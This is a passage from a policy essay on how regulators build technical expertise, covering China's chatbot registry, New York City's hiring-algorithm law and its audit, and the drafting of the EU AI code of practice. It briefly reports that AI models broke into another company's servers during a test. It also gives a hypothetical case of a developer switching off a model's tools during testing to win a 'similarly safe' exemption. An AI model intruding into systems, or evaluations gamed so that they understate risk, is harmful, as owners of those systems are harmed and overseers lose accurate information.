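Officials rely less on companies' own accounts when they examine chatbots. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that the CAC had forced ByteDance, Alibaba, Moonshot and 01.AI to take part in a review of their models (quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2*). Officials asked each model questions, many about politically sensitive topics and President Xi Jinping, as *Communist AI?* (Davies, 2024) also described. They also look at training data and safety procedures, according to The Decoder's *China orders AI companies to align their models with socialist values*. By questioning a model directly, an official can discover errors in a company's self-assessment that the filing alone could not reveal.

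By 31 October 2026 the CAC had accepted filings for 1,245 generative AI services, according to its notice of newly filed services, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告* (2026). Local offices had registered another 955 apps and functions that run on models already filed. The total for filed services was 748 at the end of 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), so the CAC was accepting about fifty a month. If regulators learn from handling many cases, as the FDA's reviewers did, the CAC's staff are well placed to learn.

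However, they have mostly practised content control. Some of the skill carries over, because drawing out an answer that a developer tried to suppress is useful in almost any safety test. But a tester can spend years on political questions without learning how to test whether a model could help someone break into a computer network. The CAC also publishes the services it accepts, but not its questions, the results or the models it rejects. Outsiders therefore lack the kind of records that let them judge the FDA and the FAA. They would probably never hear about a danger that the CAC's testers caught after a company missed it, or about one that the testers missed.

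### Back to a single law

Sheehan expected the narrow rules to lead to a national AI law, with a draft in late 2023 or 2024. The State Council, China's cabinet, had announced in June 2023 that it would start preparing one, but the plan lost momentum. In the spring of 2025 Zhou Guangquan, a senior member of the legislature's law committee, saw no urgent need for the law, according to MLex's *China's legislature weighs AI regulation, cites need for research, gradual approach* (2025). Ministries kept producing narrower texts. An industry ministry official said in Xinhua's *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026) that China had nearly 200 key AI standards by August 2026.

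The government has since changed course again. On 3 November 2026 Wang Ruomeng, an official at the planning agency, said that China would sum up its experience of governing AI, speed up work on a comprehensive law and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. Caixin's report, *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026), noted that the country still had no single AI law. ifeng's *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026) adds that agencies will regularly review the rules and revise outdated ones, and that developers should disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities.

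Drawing on past experience to write a broader law is close to what Sheehan predicted, though it is happening later than he expected. The law will also test how far officials' know-how extends. Standards for the whole life cycle would cover how companies build and train models, and the CAC has less experience with that than with what chatbots tell the public. Officials could easily add incident reports to the registry. But to judge a company's account of how its model broke into someone else's servers during a test, they would need engineers who understand such tests, and checking chatbots' answers about Xi Jinping does not teach that skill.

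## New York City's law on hiring algorithms: what an audit of the regulator found

New York City's consumer agency is much easier for outsiders to assess than the secretive CAC. The city agency wrote the rules for a law on hiring software and reviewed 32 companies under them. State auditors later reviewed the same companies.

Local Law 144, which the City Council passed in 2021, covers software that scores, ranks or sorts applicants for jobs or promotions. Large employers rely heavily on such tools. The hospital group NYU Langone Health told the city that it had received 368,536 applications for 12,796 posts in one year. Employers must have covered tools independently audited every year for bias by sex and race, publish a summary of the results, and notify candidates at least ten business days before using a tool. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. The law does not ban biased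 tools, but its supporters expected publicity to push employers towards fairer ones.

### Narrowing the definition

The Council left the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection to write the detailed rules. The department's hardest problem was deciding which tools "substantially assist or replace" human judgement and were therefore covered by the law. In June 2022 the law firm Beckage asked whether these included a spreadsheet that sorts candidates by years of experience. The law exempted spreadsheets, but Beckage pointed out, in a letter published in *Comments Received by the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*, that the wording was so convoluted that the exemption might not apply to anything.

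The department published its first draft in September 2022. The law would cover a tool only if an employer relied on its output alone, gave that output more weight than any other factor, or used it to "overrule or modify" a conclusion reached in some other way. The second draft, published that December as a *Notice of Public Hearing and Opportunity to Comment on Proposed Rules* (2022), dropped "or modify". If a manager rates a candidate as strong after reading the candidate's CV, then lowers the rating to fair after seeing the software's score, the score has modified the manager's conclusion, but the employer can now argue that the score did not overrule it.

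The department had therefore narrowed the law in its first draft, and employers' groups then asked it to go further. ADP, a payroll company that sells hiring tools, welcomed the draft because it left out "supplemental uses of machine learning technology". The US Chamber of Commerce wanted the rules to cover only tools that employers relied on exclusively. The department didn't go that far. It said comments had led it to make the definition more focused, but it didn't say who had made them.

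Critics predicted this outcome in their January 2023 comments to the department. Sanford Heisler Sharp, a law firm that represents workers, said employers would describe every tool as one factor among many. BABL AI, a company that audits algorithms, said employers very rarely used software in any of the three ways the draft described. A recruiter usually sees the score beside the candidate's profile and other test results, so an employer can always say that the score was not decisive. The department kept its definition even though a specialist had told it how companies use these tools, so it may have had legal or political reasons for ignoring the advice.

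Under the final rule, two employers can use the same software and only one needs an audit, depending on how each describes its hiring process. Fisher Phillips, a law firm for employers, advises that the law doesn't cover a company if its human managers play the predominant role in hiring.

Industry lost other arguments. The first draft would have let a company's own staff audit a tool if they had not helped to build or use it. The second draft excluded anyone who worked for, or had a financial interest in, the employer or the vendor. ADP and the Chamber asked the department to reverse that change, but it refused. The *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) also widened the definition of machine learning by deleting a condition about how developers refine their tools. BABL AI had warned that a company could design a simple algorithm that did not meet that condition.

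The officials also heard from a wider range of people than EPA did on its air toxics rules, where industry sent 81 per cent of the comments. Statisticians, auditing companies and the New York Civil Liberties Union commented on the second draft, according to the department's page *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*. Written comments on that draft ran to 175 pages and testimony lasted 40 minutes, according to an article on JD Supra, a site for lawyers' commentary. The department postponed enforcement twice, from January to April and then to July 2023. It ordered the first delay because it had received so many comments that it wanted another hearing, according to Fisher Phillips' *Happy Early New Year*.

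### The impact ratio

The rules require auditors to calculate an impact ratio for each group of applicants. For a tool that selects people, this is the group's selection rate, meaning the share of its applicants who moved forward, divided by the highest rate of any group. In the department's example, a tool advances 412 of 797 white applicants, or 52 per cent, and 170 of 390 Black applicants, or 44 per cent. White applicants have the highest rate, so the impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.84.

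The rules set no pass mark. Employers usually judge the ratio by the "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb from federal discrimination law under which a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination. Fred Oswald of Rice University told the department that this can mislead. If an employer selects 2 per cent of one group and 1.5 per cent of another, the ratio is 0.75, although the rates differ by half a percentage point. If it selects 95 per cent and 76 per cent, the ratio is 0.8, although the rates differ by 19 points.

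For tools that only give scores, the first draft told auditors to divide a group's average score by the average of the highest-scoring group. Seyfarth, another law firm for employers, objected in its *Comments Regarding Proposed Rules to the Use of Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2022) that averages ignore how scores vary, and urged the department to consult statisticians and labour economists. Suppose 100 men all score 72 and 100 women all score 65. The ratio of the averages is 0.90, but an employer who interviews only people who score above 70 rejects every woman.

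In the second draft the department replaced averages with the share of each group that scores above the median of all applicants. In this example the median is 68.5, and all of the men but none of the women score above it, so the women's ratio is zero. This was an improvement, and the department made it because it had published a draft that specialists could criticise. Holistic AI, another auditing company, warned that some patterns of scores could make the new measure misleading too.

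The department did not act on a more serious warning. Liz O'Sullivan of the auditing company Parity wrote, in a comment on the department's page *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2022), that a tool could treat nurses fairly and discriminate heavily among engineers, and still look acceptable if an auditor pooled the two jobs. The following figures are invented:

| Job | Women advanced | Men advanced | Women's impact ratio |
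|---|---|---|---|
| Nursing | 240 of 400 (60%) | 50 of 100 (50%) | 1.00 |
| Engineering | 20 of 100 (20%) | 160 of 400 (40%) | 0.50 |
| Both jobs together | 260 of 500 (52%) | 210 of 500 (42%) | 1.00 |

In the pooled figures, women get through at a higher rate than men, and the men's ratio is 0.81, so neither sex falls below 0.8. But women who apply for engineering jobs get through at half the men's rate. The final rule requires separate ratios by sex, by race and for combinations of the two, but not by kind of job. *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, June 2026) reports a Stanford study that found tools can pass bias audits and still discriminate by race and role.

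### Looking for the audits

Less than four months after the law took effect, 155 students at Cornell University searched employers' websites for bias audits and notices to candidates. Each student checked several employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each, as a determined applicant might. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices across 391 employers. Among the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York City, they found 14 audit reports and 12 notices.

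The other employers did not necessarily break the law. They might not use such a tool, might have decided that theirs falls outside the definition, or might still be looking for an auditor. They might also have commissioned an audit and kept the result private, or posted the report where the students missed it. The researchers use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider who finds no audit report cannot tell whether the employer is breaking the law. Consumer Reports, a consumer organisation, wrote to the employers on the researchers' behalf, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them.

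The sample came mainly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so the results may not hold for shops or warehouses. The students also did not submit applications, so they could not see notices that employers email afterwards. But published audits remained scarce. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) collected every public audit report they could find up to November 2024. They found 44, including audits for about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies.

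The published results were also suspiciously good. Of the 386 impact ratios the Cornell researchers collected, only nine were below 0.8. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, score below 0.8, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Employers have a financial reason to withhold a bad result, because a year of daily fines comes to at most $547,500 and publishing could lead to a much more expensive discrimination lawsuit.

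### Reviewing the reviewer

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the department's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, these concerned the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and whether companies had posted the results properly.

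The Comptroller's staff called these potential violations, and the department has not agreed to investigate them all, so some may turn out not to be violations. But even if only half of the 17 were real, the department would still have missed most of them.

The review also covered easy cases. Its 32 companies came from publications by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union that listed employers with published audits, so all of them had made some effort to comply. The review could not have caught an employer that had hidden its audit or never commissioned one.

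DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the department's staff had a formal Enforcement Workbook for deciding whether a company had broken the law, and could consult the city's Office of Technology and Innovation. The Comptroller found that they used neither when judging potential violations. Anyone with a checklist could have found some of the faults, such as a missing web page, so the poor result is partly evidence of careless work. But judging whether an auditor used suitable data takes some knowledge of statistics, which the technology office might have supplied.

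The department also received few complaints. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 hotline to report a hiring tool, 75 per cent of their calls never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer. The department had not looked into why it received so few complaints, although applicants rarely know that software has scored them and can't easily tell whether the law covers that software. The Cornell researchers thought that the law gave the department no power to investigate without a complaint, but the Comptroller found that the department was free to look for violations and rarely did.

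### What the drafting taught

The department's officials learned a good deal from drafting the rules, including why averages are a poor test of bias, which conflicts of interest an auditor might have, and where employers and workers' lawyers disagreed about the law's scope. All of this came from outsiders, but the outsiders had opposing interests, and the officials sided against industry often enough to show that they were weighing the arguments.

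The officials who wrote New York's rules did not have to learn how to examine a hiring tool, because the rules left that to the auditors. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the auditor, or some standards body, has to decide how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The rules also don't specify whether the audit covers the tool alone or the whole hiring process around it. Drafting is supposed to teach officials by forcing them to answer such questions. The FDA's staff had to define a good drug trial in 1970 because they would have to defend their refusals in court, but New York's department never has to approve or refuse a hiring tool.

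Enforcing the law also gave the department's staff little practice. Employers post their audits on their own websites and don't have to send them to the department, so it doesn't build up a collection of audits to compare. The State Comptroller's auditors had not written the city's rules, but they found far more possible violations in the same 32 cases than the department that wrote them.

### After the audit

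The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it lacked the resources to do much more than respond to complaints. But under its own definition, evidence of non-compliance is very hard to find. The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. It promised to consult the technology office, check that employers renew their audits every year, and ask for demonstrations of the tools. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a way of finding violations without relying on complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller's staff had found.

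In 2026, Sam Levine, who had run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became the department's commissioner, and Mayor Zohran Mamdani gave it more money and staff. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a new Research and Analytics Division and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. The division, led by Sam Krinsky, has helped recover $131.5 million from DoorDash for delivery workers, according to Law360's *NYC Data Chief On $131M DoorDash Wage Deal, New Division*. In *Local Law 25 of 2026*, the City Council also ordered a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees.

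The city is now hiring the technical staff it still lacked after two rounds of drafting. The commissioner can subpoena a company's records, so analysts who can work through a delivery company's pay data could also use an employer's applicant files to recalculate its impact ratios separately for nurses and engineers.

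## The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI: who wrote it and who informed it

New York's officials wrote the city's rules on hiring software themselves. The European Union asked 13 outside experts to write its detailed rules for the models behind products such as ChatGPT. Consultants handled much of the paperwork, while EU officials organised the meetings and gave legal advice. Drafting can only teach the people who take part in it, so it matters how these three groups shared the work.

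### A late addition to the AI Act

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The proposal classified AI systems by their intended use, so software that decides who gets into a university faced stricter rules than a spam filter. This approach doesn't work for a model that can do both jobs, so lawmakers added separate rules for general-purpose models later in the negotiations, as Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt describe in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026). They settled the terms in a 36-hour session in December 2023.

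The AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to document it and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Providers of models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk must also evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. It does not specify which tests a provider must run, who should run them, or what result should stop a release.

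Detailed rules on AI go out of date quickly, so legislators had a reason to be vague, and the Act left the detail to a code of practice. The European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2025) describes the code as guidance on how companies can technically meet the Act's high-level duties. The AI Office, a new unit inside the Commission, had to have it ready by 2 May 2025, nine months after the Act came into force. Companies don't have to follow the code, but those that do can rely on it to show that they comply with the Act. The rest have to show compliance some other way.

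### Thirteen authors

The AI Office opened the drafting on 30 September 2024 with an online meeting of nearly 1,000 people from companies, universities, campaign groups and governments. It had already chosen the 13 chairs and vice-chairs, who had to be free of financial interests in the outcome. They led four working groups on transparency and copyright, the assessment of systemic risk, technical safeguards, and governance inside the companies. Most of the 13 were researchers. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical safeguards, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired the one on governance.

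Several of the drafters had already studied how to regulate AI. Anka Reuel, a vice-chair, was the first author of the 2024 article on AI laws relying on tests that did not yet exist, and she now had to help make one of those laws workable. Rishi Bommasani, another vice-chair, would also be a lead writer of California's report on frontier AI. Nitarshan Rajkumar, a third vice-chair, had helped to set up Britain's AI Safety Institute. Drafting the code may have improved their understanding, but the EU gained most of their expertise by appointing them.

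The chairs published the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) on 14 November, about six weeks after the opening meeting. Under many of the measures, they listed questions they could not yet answer. For example, they asked what counts as a serious incident and when letting outsiders test a model before release would be counterproductive. They used drafting as a way to learn, and their draft suited that purpose better than New York's first draft, which presented a weak statistical measure as settled.

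The chairs had very little time to use the feedback. Participants had two weeks to reply and sent 354 written submissions, and the chairs published the next version three weeks after that deadline. In the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), they explained that they had concentrated on clarifications and added detail, and that if a passage had not changed, they "simply may not have addressed these aspects yet". Wagner's account of information capture begins with this kind of overload, although here no single industry caused it. Responses on the general feedback form fell from about 229 on the second draft to 158 on the third, though participants could also use separate forms for individual working groups.

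The third draft followed on 11 March 2025, and the final code on 10 July, ten weeks late.

### Officials and consultants

In the second draft, the chairs listed the AI Office's contribution as organisational support and legal advice. Its staff had also selected the chairs, admitted the participants and run the meetings. An official who attended could learn a good deal, including which arguments the experts took seriously. But the chairs had to decide questions such as how much access a tester needs and how to tell a dangerous model from a harmless one. If officials learn by having to answer precise questions, the AI Office had left the most instructive part of the job to the chairs.

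It had also hired a consortium of the French consultancy Wavestone, the Italian consultancy Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank. According to insiders quoted in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, the consortium managed relations with participants, collected questions before meetings, and reviewed or summarised written submissions for the drafters. Wavestone would not say what it did, citing its customers' privacy.

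All three contractors had ties to companies the code was meant to cover. Microsoft chose Wavestone in 2023 to help French companies adopt its Copilot assistant, and named it a partner of the year at the end of 2024, while Wavestone was working for the AI Office. Intellera belongs to Accenture, which sells services built on the big American models. Apple, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft were all paying members of CEPS. In June 2025 campaigners complained about these ties to the EU Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions. Kroet (2025), in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, noted that the Commission's own tender had barred contractors with conflicting interests that might affect their work. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the campaigners consulted, said that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest but could be a problem from a democratic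 point of view.

Nobody has shown that the consultants slanted a summary. But even a fair summary loses detail, as FDA reviewers found when they had to rely on short reports of their colleagues' company visits. A summary of 354 submissions might record that "several providers objected to the access requirements" and drop the one paragraph that explained why. Anyone at the AI Office who worked from the summaries would have learned much more about what people wanted than about whether they were right.

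### Who could speak

In late April 2025, shortly before the code was due, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl published an investigation of how it was drafted. Both groups campaign against corporate influence on politics, so they were looking for evidence of it. They interviewed insiders, several of whom would speak only anonymously, and obtained confidential lobbying papers that companies had sent to EU governments.

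Their central finding was that model providers had workshops with the chairs that no one else could attend. Fifteen American companies were on the reported invitation list, nearly half of the total, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI. The other 350 or so organisations attended working group meetings and crowded plenaries. They had to submit questions in advance through an app, where other participants voted on them, and the AI Office normally took the top ten. Participants could not unmute themselves or post comments, and could react to a speaker only with emojis. They had to apply to speak about a document before they had seen it. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council wanted to find allies but could not get a full list of participants, so she wrote down the names she saw on screen and looked them up afterwards.

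The Commission denied favouring anyone. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that all participants had the same opportunity to engage "through the same channels" (Kroet, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). That is hard to reconcile with the Commission's announcements, which invited providers to special workshops because the code was addressed mainly to them. The Commission promised every participant minutes of the first of these workshops, and repeated the promise in December in *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024), but the campaigners' sources said they never received any. A workshop for civil society took place only after the third draft, when the chairs told participants that only minor changes were possible.

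In a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025, Google complained that model developers were "heavily outweighed by other stakeholders". Google was right about the number of organisations, since fewer than one in ten were model providers. For the EPA's air toxics rules, by contrast, industry sent most of the comments. But the number of organisations is a poor guide to who informed the code, because an hour of discussion with the chairs is worth far more than a seat in a plenary with a muted microphone.

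One defence of the workshops is that a rule on testing AI models has to start from how companies test them now, which the developers know best. Without the workshops, the chairs might have written something like the Chinese demand for "true and accurate" output. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain told the campaigners that the arrangement "could be seen as a compromise", since the Act did not oblige the AI Office to include civil society at all. The developers' knowledge is a good reason to hold the workshops, but it doesn't explain why the other participants did not receive the minutes. The academics among them could have used the minutes to tell the chairs which of the developers' claims were wrong.

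### The same words from two rivals

The campaigners' most striking documents concern discrimination. The second draft listed systemic risks that companies had to assess, such as help with nuclear weapons or the loss of human control over AI, and other risks that they only had to consider. It put large-scale illegal discrimination on the first list. In papers sent to EU governments, Google and Microsoft used identical wording to argue for moving it to the second list. The third draft moved it there.

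Corporate Europe Observatory concludes that the two companies coordinated their positions, though both may instead have copied a text from a trade association. Competitors confirm each other when they independently report the same thing about a technology, which is why it helped the imaginary official Marta to hear from three competing companies. Here the two companies used the same paragraph, so it counts as only one piece of evidence, but a drafter who received only a summary would not know that the wording matched.

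The chairs may have had a legal reason for the change. The Act defines systemic risk as specific to the most capable models, and much weaker software can discriminate on a large scale, as hiring tools do. But the same definition mentions harm to fundamental rights, and the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) objected that making such risks optional contradicted the Act's text and intent. The dispute was about how to read the law, and neither side gave the drafters new information about how models work. It shows that companies had influence, but not that they controlled what the drafters knew.

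The copyright rules changed in a similar way. An early draft expected companies to carry out due diligence on datasets they obtained from others. The third draft required them to make "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information" about those datasets.

### Outside evaluation, draft by draft

A safety measure that industry opposed without success is more informative, because each version shows what the drafters had learned by then. In the first draft, the chairs proposed "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment" for models with systemic risk, and gave the AI Office and third-party evaluators as examples of who might do it. The Decoder pointed out at the time that the Act did not provide for such outside audits. The Act's recital 114, part of the explanatory text before the articles, allows companies to use internal or external testing. The chairs also had doubts, and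 asked under the measure what makes an outside evaluator suitable and how the code could allow for "the current immaturity of the industry".

The second draft was much more detailed. A company would have to give outside evaluators, on request, enough time, engineering help, computing power and "non-restrictive" access to the model. Whoever wrote this understood testing. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and often add filters that block certain answers. If an evaluator asks the public version how to make a nerve agent and gets a refusal, that doesn't show whether the model could answer without these safeguards. Someone who steals the model or finds a way round the refusals might still get the answer. To find out, the evaluator may need a version without the safeguards, and engineers to help run it.

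The companies objected within weeks. Germany requires lobbyists to publish the papers they send to its ministries, so some of these objections are public in full. On 10 February 2025, according to the register entry *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz* (2025), Microsoft sent the economy ministry *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*. Microsoft argued that the access requirements went far beyond existing norms, under which companies give selected assessors access on strict conditions. It also wanted credit for other methods, such as paying members of the public who report flaws. A week later Google sent the finance ministry its *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*. Google argued that mandatory outside assessment contradicted the Act, could expose trade secrets and would create bottlenecks.

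Companies could also make their case to governments, whose representatives sit on the AI Board, which had to approve the code. They could do this whether or not they spoke at a plenary. Google's entry in the register, *Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle und Sicherstellung von internationaler Harmonisierung* (2025), lists a 102-page paper sent to the economy ministry on 15 January, the deadline for comments on the second draft. The paper was probably a copy of Google's reply. The campaigners interviewed people at organisations where one or two staff were following the whole process.

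The chairs kept the requirement in the third draft and made parts of it stricter. Companies had to arrange outside assessment both before and after release. The draft emphasised "white-box" or "grey-box" access, which lets testers examine all or some of a model's internal workings, and it listed qualifications, such as a doctorate, for the people doing the tests. Microsoft answered on 8 April with *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*. It wanted outside assessment to be optional, and encouraged before release only if three conditions were met:

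- the model posed additional risks compared with those already on the market;
- the company lacked the expertise to assess the risks itself;
- the company could find qualified assessors, who were scarce.

The final code still requires independent outside evaluation, with two exemptions, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. A company can skip it if the new model is "similarly safe" to one already assessed, or if it has looked for a qualified evaluator and found none. These exemptions closely resemble the first and third of Microsoft's conditions. The code rightly omits the second, which would have limited the requirement to companies without expertise. That would have exempted the most important companies, because those with the most advanced models have the most experts.

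Microsoft was not solely responsible for the exemptions. The chairs had raised the shortage of evaluators in November, and other participants probably mentioned it too. The chairs accepted an argument that was true and could be checked without relying on Microsoft. They rejected the claim that companies should be free to choose internal testing, though it had some support in the Act's text. This is good evidence that the drafters had real technical understanding, but those drafters were the 13 chairs, who did not work for the EU.

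Officials will also need technical knowledge to judge the exemptions. Suppose outside testers give a model 100 expert questions on handling dangerous viruses, and it answers 10 correctly. Three months later the company releases an update that answers 11, and declares it similarly safe. The update can now search scientific papers and run laboratory software, but the company switched both functions off for the test. An official can reject the exemption only if they think to ask how the company ran the test. For the other exemption, officials need to know who the capable evaluators are to tell whether a company made a real search for them or a token one.

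### What only a developer would notice

Some of the companies' objections contained information that was hard to get elsewhere. Under one proposed indicator, companies would commit a set percentage of their engineering hours to assessing risks. In its February paper, Microsoft replied that this would discourage automation. Suppose a company's engineers spend 10,000 hours on a model, 800 of them on safety tests. If they automate half of that testing, they do the same tests in 400 hours, and the share drops from 8 per cent to about 4. The company would look less careful even though it had only become more efficient. An official who had never run such tests could easily miss this.

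Other objections looked just as technical but needed more scrutiny. The third draft asked providers to submit forecasts of a model's capabilities and risks four weeks after notifying the AI Office of the model. Microsoft replied that training would usually still be under way, so the information would be incomplete and misleading. That is true, but a forecast is useful because it comes early. By comparing it with the finished model, AI Office staff could learn how well the developer predicts its own product, which is one of the most important things to know about a company training a new model.

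Few languages besides English have good tests, so Microsoft also wanted to limit tests in other languages to those that a provider claims to support. Under that rule, a company could reduce its testing by listing fewer languages, even though its model would still answer in unlisted ones such as Estonian.

The drafters needed someone who could separate the first objection from the other two, and Bengio and his colleagues were well able to do so. But even if they had judged every objection correctly, they would have faced a deeper limitation, because developers could describe the tests they ran but had no reason to describe those they had decided against. Küsters, in *Feedback on the Third Draft of the GPAI CoP*, warned for the German think tank cep that the code might merely legitimise existing practice. The outside evaluation requirement partly answers this concern, since Microsoft had argued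 that the requirement went well beyond current norms.

### The last months

The evidence is weakest for the period after 30 March 2025, when the last public round of comments closed and the chairs began working on the final text in private. Pressure on the Commission was growing. The US mission to the EU sent a letter opposing the code in April, and in early July the heads of leading European companies asked for a two-year pause in applying the rules.

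Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, reported in June that the Commission had held separate meetings with a few leading American companies and shown the latest version only to them. Paul Nemitz had recently retired as a director at the Commission, and Amin Oueslati worked at The Future Society, a think tank that followed the drafting closely. They argued that some in the EU had come to judge the code's success by whether big companies signed it, so companies could extract concessions by threatening not to sign. A civil society representative made a similar point to Corporate Europe Observatory, saying that without those signatures the code would be "a joke".

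EPA's unrecorded contacts with industry came before it published a proposal, so outsiders could still challenge the result in the comment period. With the EU code, the private contacts came at the end, when outsiders could no longer comment. Without a record of what companies asked for after March, nobody can tell which of the last changes reflected new information and which reflected bargaining.

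### Who signed

Most of the big developers signed the code. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission) lists 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Google signed while still expressing concerns about the effect of the EU's rules on innovation, Kroet (2025) reported in *Google will sign up to EU's AI Code despite concerns*. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets its transparency and copyright duties.

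Meta announced in February 2025 that it would not sign the code, five months before the code was final, so it can't have based that decision on the finished text. In July its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said the code's "over-reach" would hold back advanced AI in Europe. The AI Act still applies to Meta. Companies that follow the code use methods that officials already know, but Meta can propose its own, and the AI Office must then work out whether they are as good. Regulating developers that refuse to sign therefore requires the most technical understanding.

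*The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025), from the British think tank Chatham House, defended the drafting process. It acknowledged complaints about privileged access and about a pace and technical level that shut people out. It still judged the process transparent and inclusive enough to be a model for other governments, and took the signatures as a sign that companies complain about European rules but mostly comply. The signatures support the critics equally well, since companies are more willing to sign a weak code. The requirement for outside evaluation is better evidence for Chatham House's view, because Google and Microsoft had both opposed it in writing and still signed the code, which kept it in a qualified form.

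### Where the knowledge went

The chairs were deliberately independent, which protected the text from influence by both the Commission and the companies. It also meant that the most knowledgeable people in the process could leave when it ended, taking what they had learned with them. Bengio, for instance, launched a non-profit research organisation, LawZero, a month before the code was published. The drafting could have raised the EU's own understanding only if the AI Office hired some of the drafters or their assistants, or if its staff learned by working with them.

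The Commission holds the written submissions and the contractors' progress reports, so a new official could read the arguments for and against almost every measure. But the code doesn't explain why the chairs accepted some arguments and rejected others. Chatham House urged the AI Office to work with the chairs on a public report about the hard choices they faced, mainly to help regulators elsewhere. The report would be at least as useful to the AI Office itself, which has to review the code regularly and encourage updates as the technology changes.

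For now, officials discuss how to apply the code mainly with the companies that signed it, through a taskforce that the signatories set up and the AI Office chairs. This gives the office's staff regular contact with people who know the models well, and is probably the best training the code has provided for them. The campaigners, academics and rights holders who took part in the plenaries have no seats on the taskforce.

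## The EU AI Office after the code: staff, information requests and testing

When the 13 chairs finished the code in July 2025, the AI Office took over a text that outsiders had written. For the next year, the office could only ask companies how they were applying the code. It gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Less than two weeks earlier, OpenAI had confirmed that its models had broken into another company's computers during a test, so the office faced a hard case almost immediately.

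### Counting the staff

The office has grown more slowly than the Commission planned. At its launch in 2024, Commissioner Thierry Breton spoke of its "140 talented women and men", as quoted in BABL AI's *European Commission Establishes AI Office to Lead in Safe and Trustworthy AI*. In autumn 2025, Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* put the staff at more than 125, with another 35 planned by the end of that year, which would have made about 160. In June 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told a member of the European Parliament that the office had more than 140, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. It had apparently gained about 15 people since autumn 2025.

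In November 2025, Bertuzzi reported a plan for 53 more staff (*EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations*, 2025). At the end of July 2026, the Associated Press reported that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies (*EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, ABC News, 2026). If all 38 are in addition to the June total, the office will have about 180 staff, but some of them may be filling posts from the November plan.

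Most of the AI Office's staff don't examine advanced models. The European Commission lists six units in the office, including one for robotics and one for health. Virkkunen said more than 40 people worked in the safety unit, most with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. A month later, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gave a figure of 36 for the unit that evaluates models. The two counts may treat vacancies or temporary staff differently. Either way, about 40 people oversee every developer of the most advanced models. The FAA office that supervised Boeing's designees had 45 staff for a single manufacturer, and it still missed the flaw in MCAS.

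The office now also supervises chatbots and other AI systems built on a model from the same developer, as well as AI built into the largest online platforms. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, warned that these duties would worsen its staff shortage. He cited a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. In December 2024, MEP Axel Voss had argued that the safety and compliance units alone needed at least 200.

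### Why hiring took so long

In autumn 2025 the office was advertising salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, with little tax to pay. The Irish MEP Michael McNamara, quoted in Transformer, said these would be good salaries in almost any other sector. Technical staff at the top AI companies can easily earn more than a million dollars.

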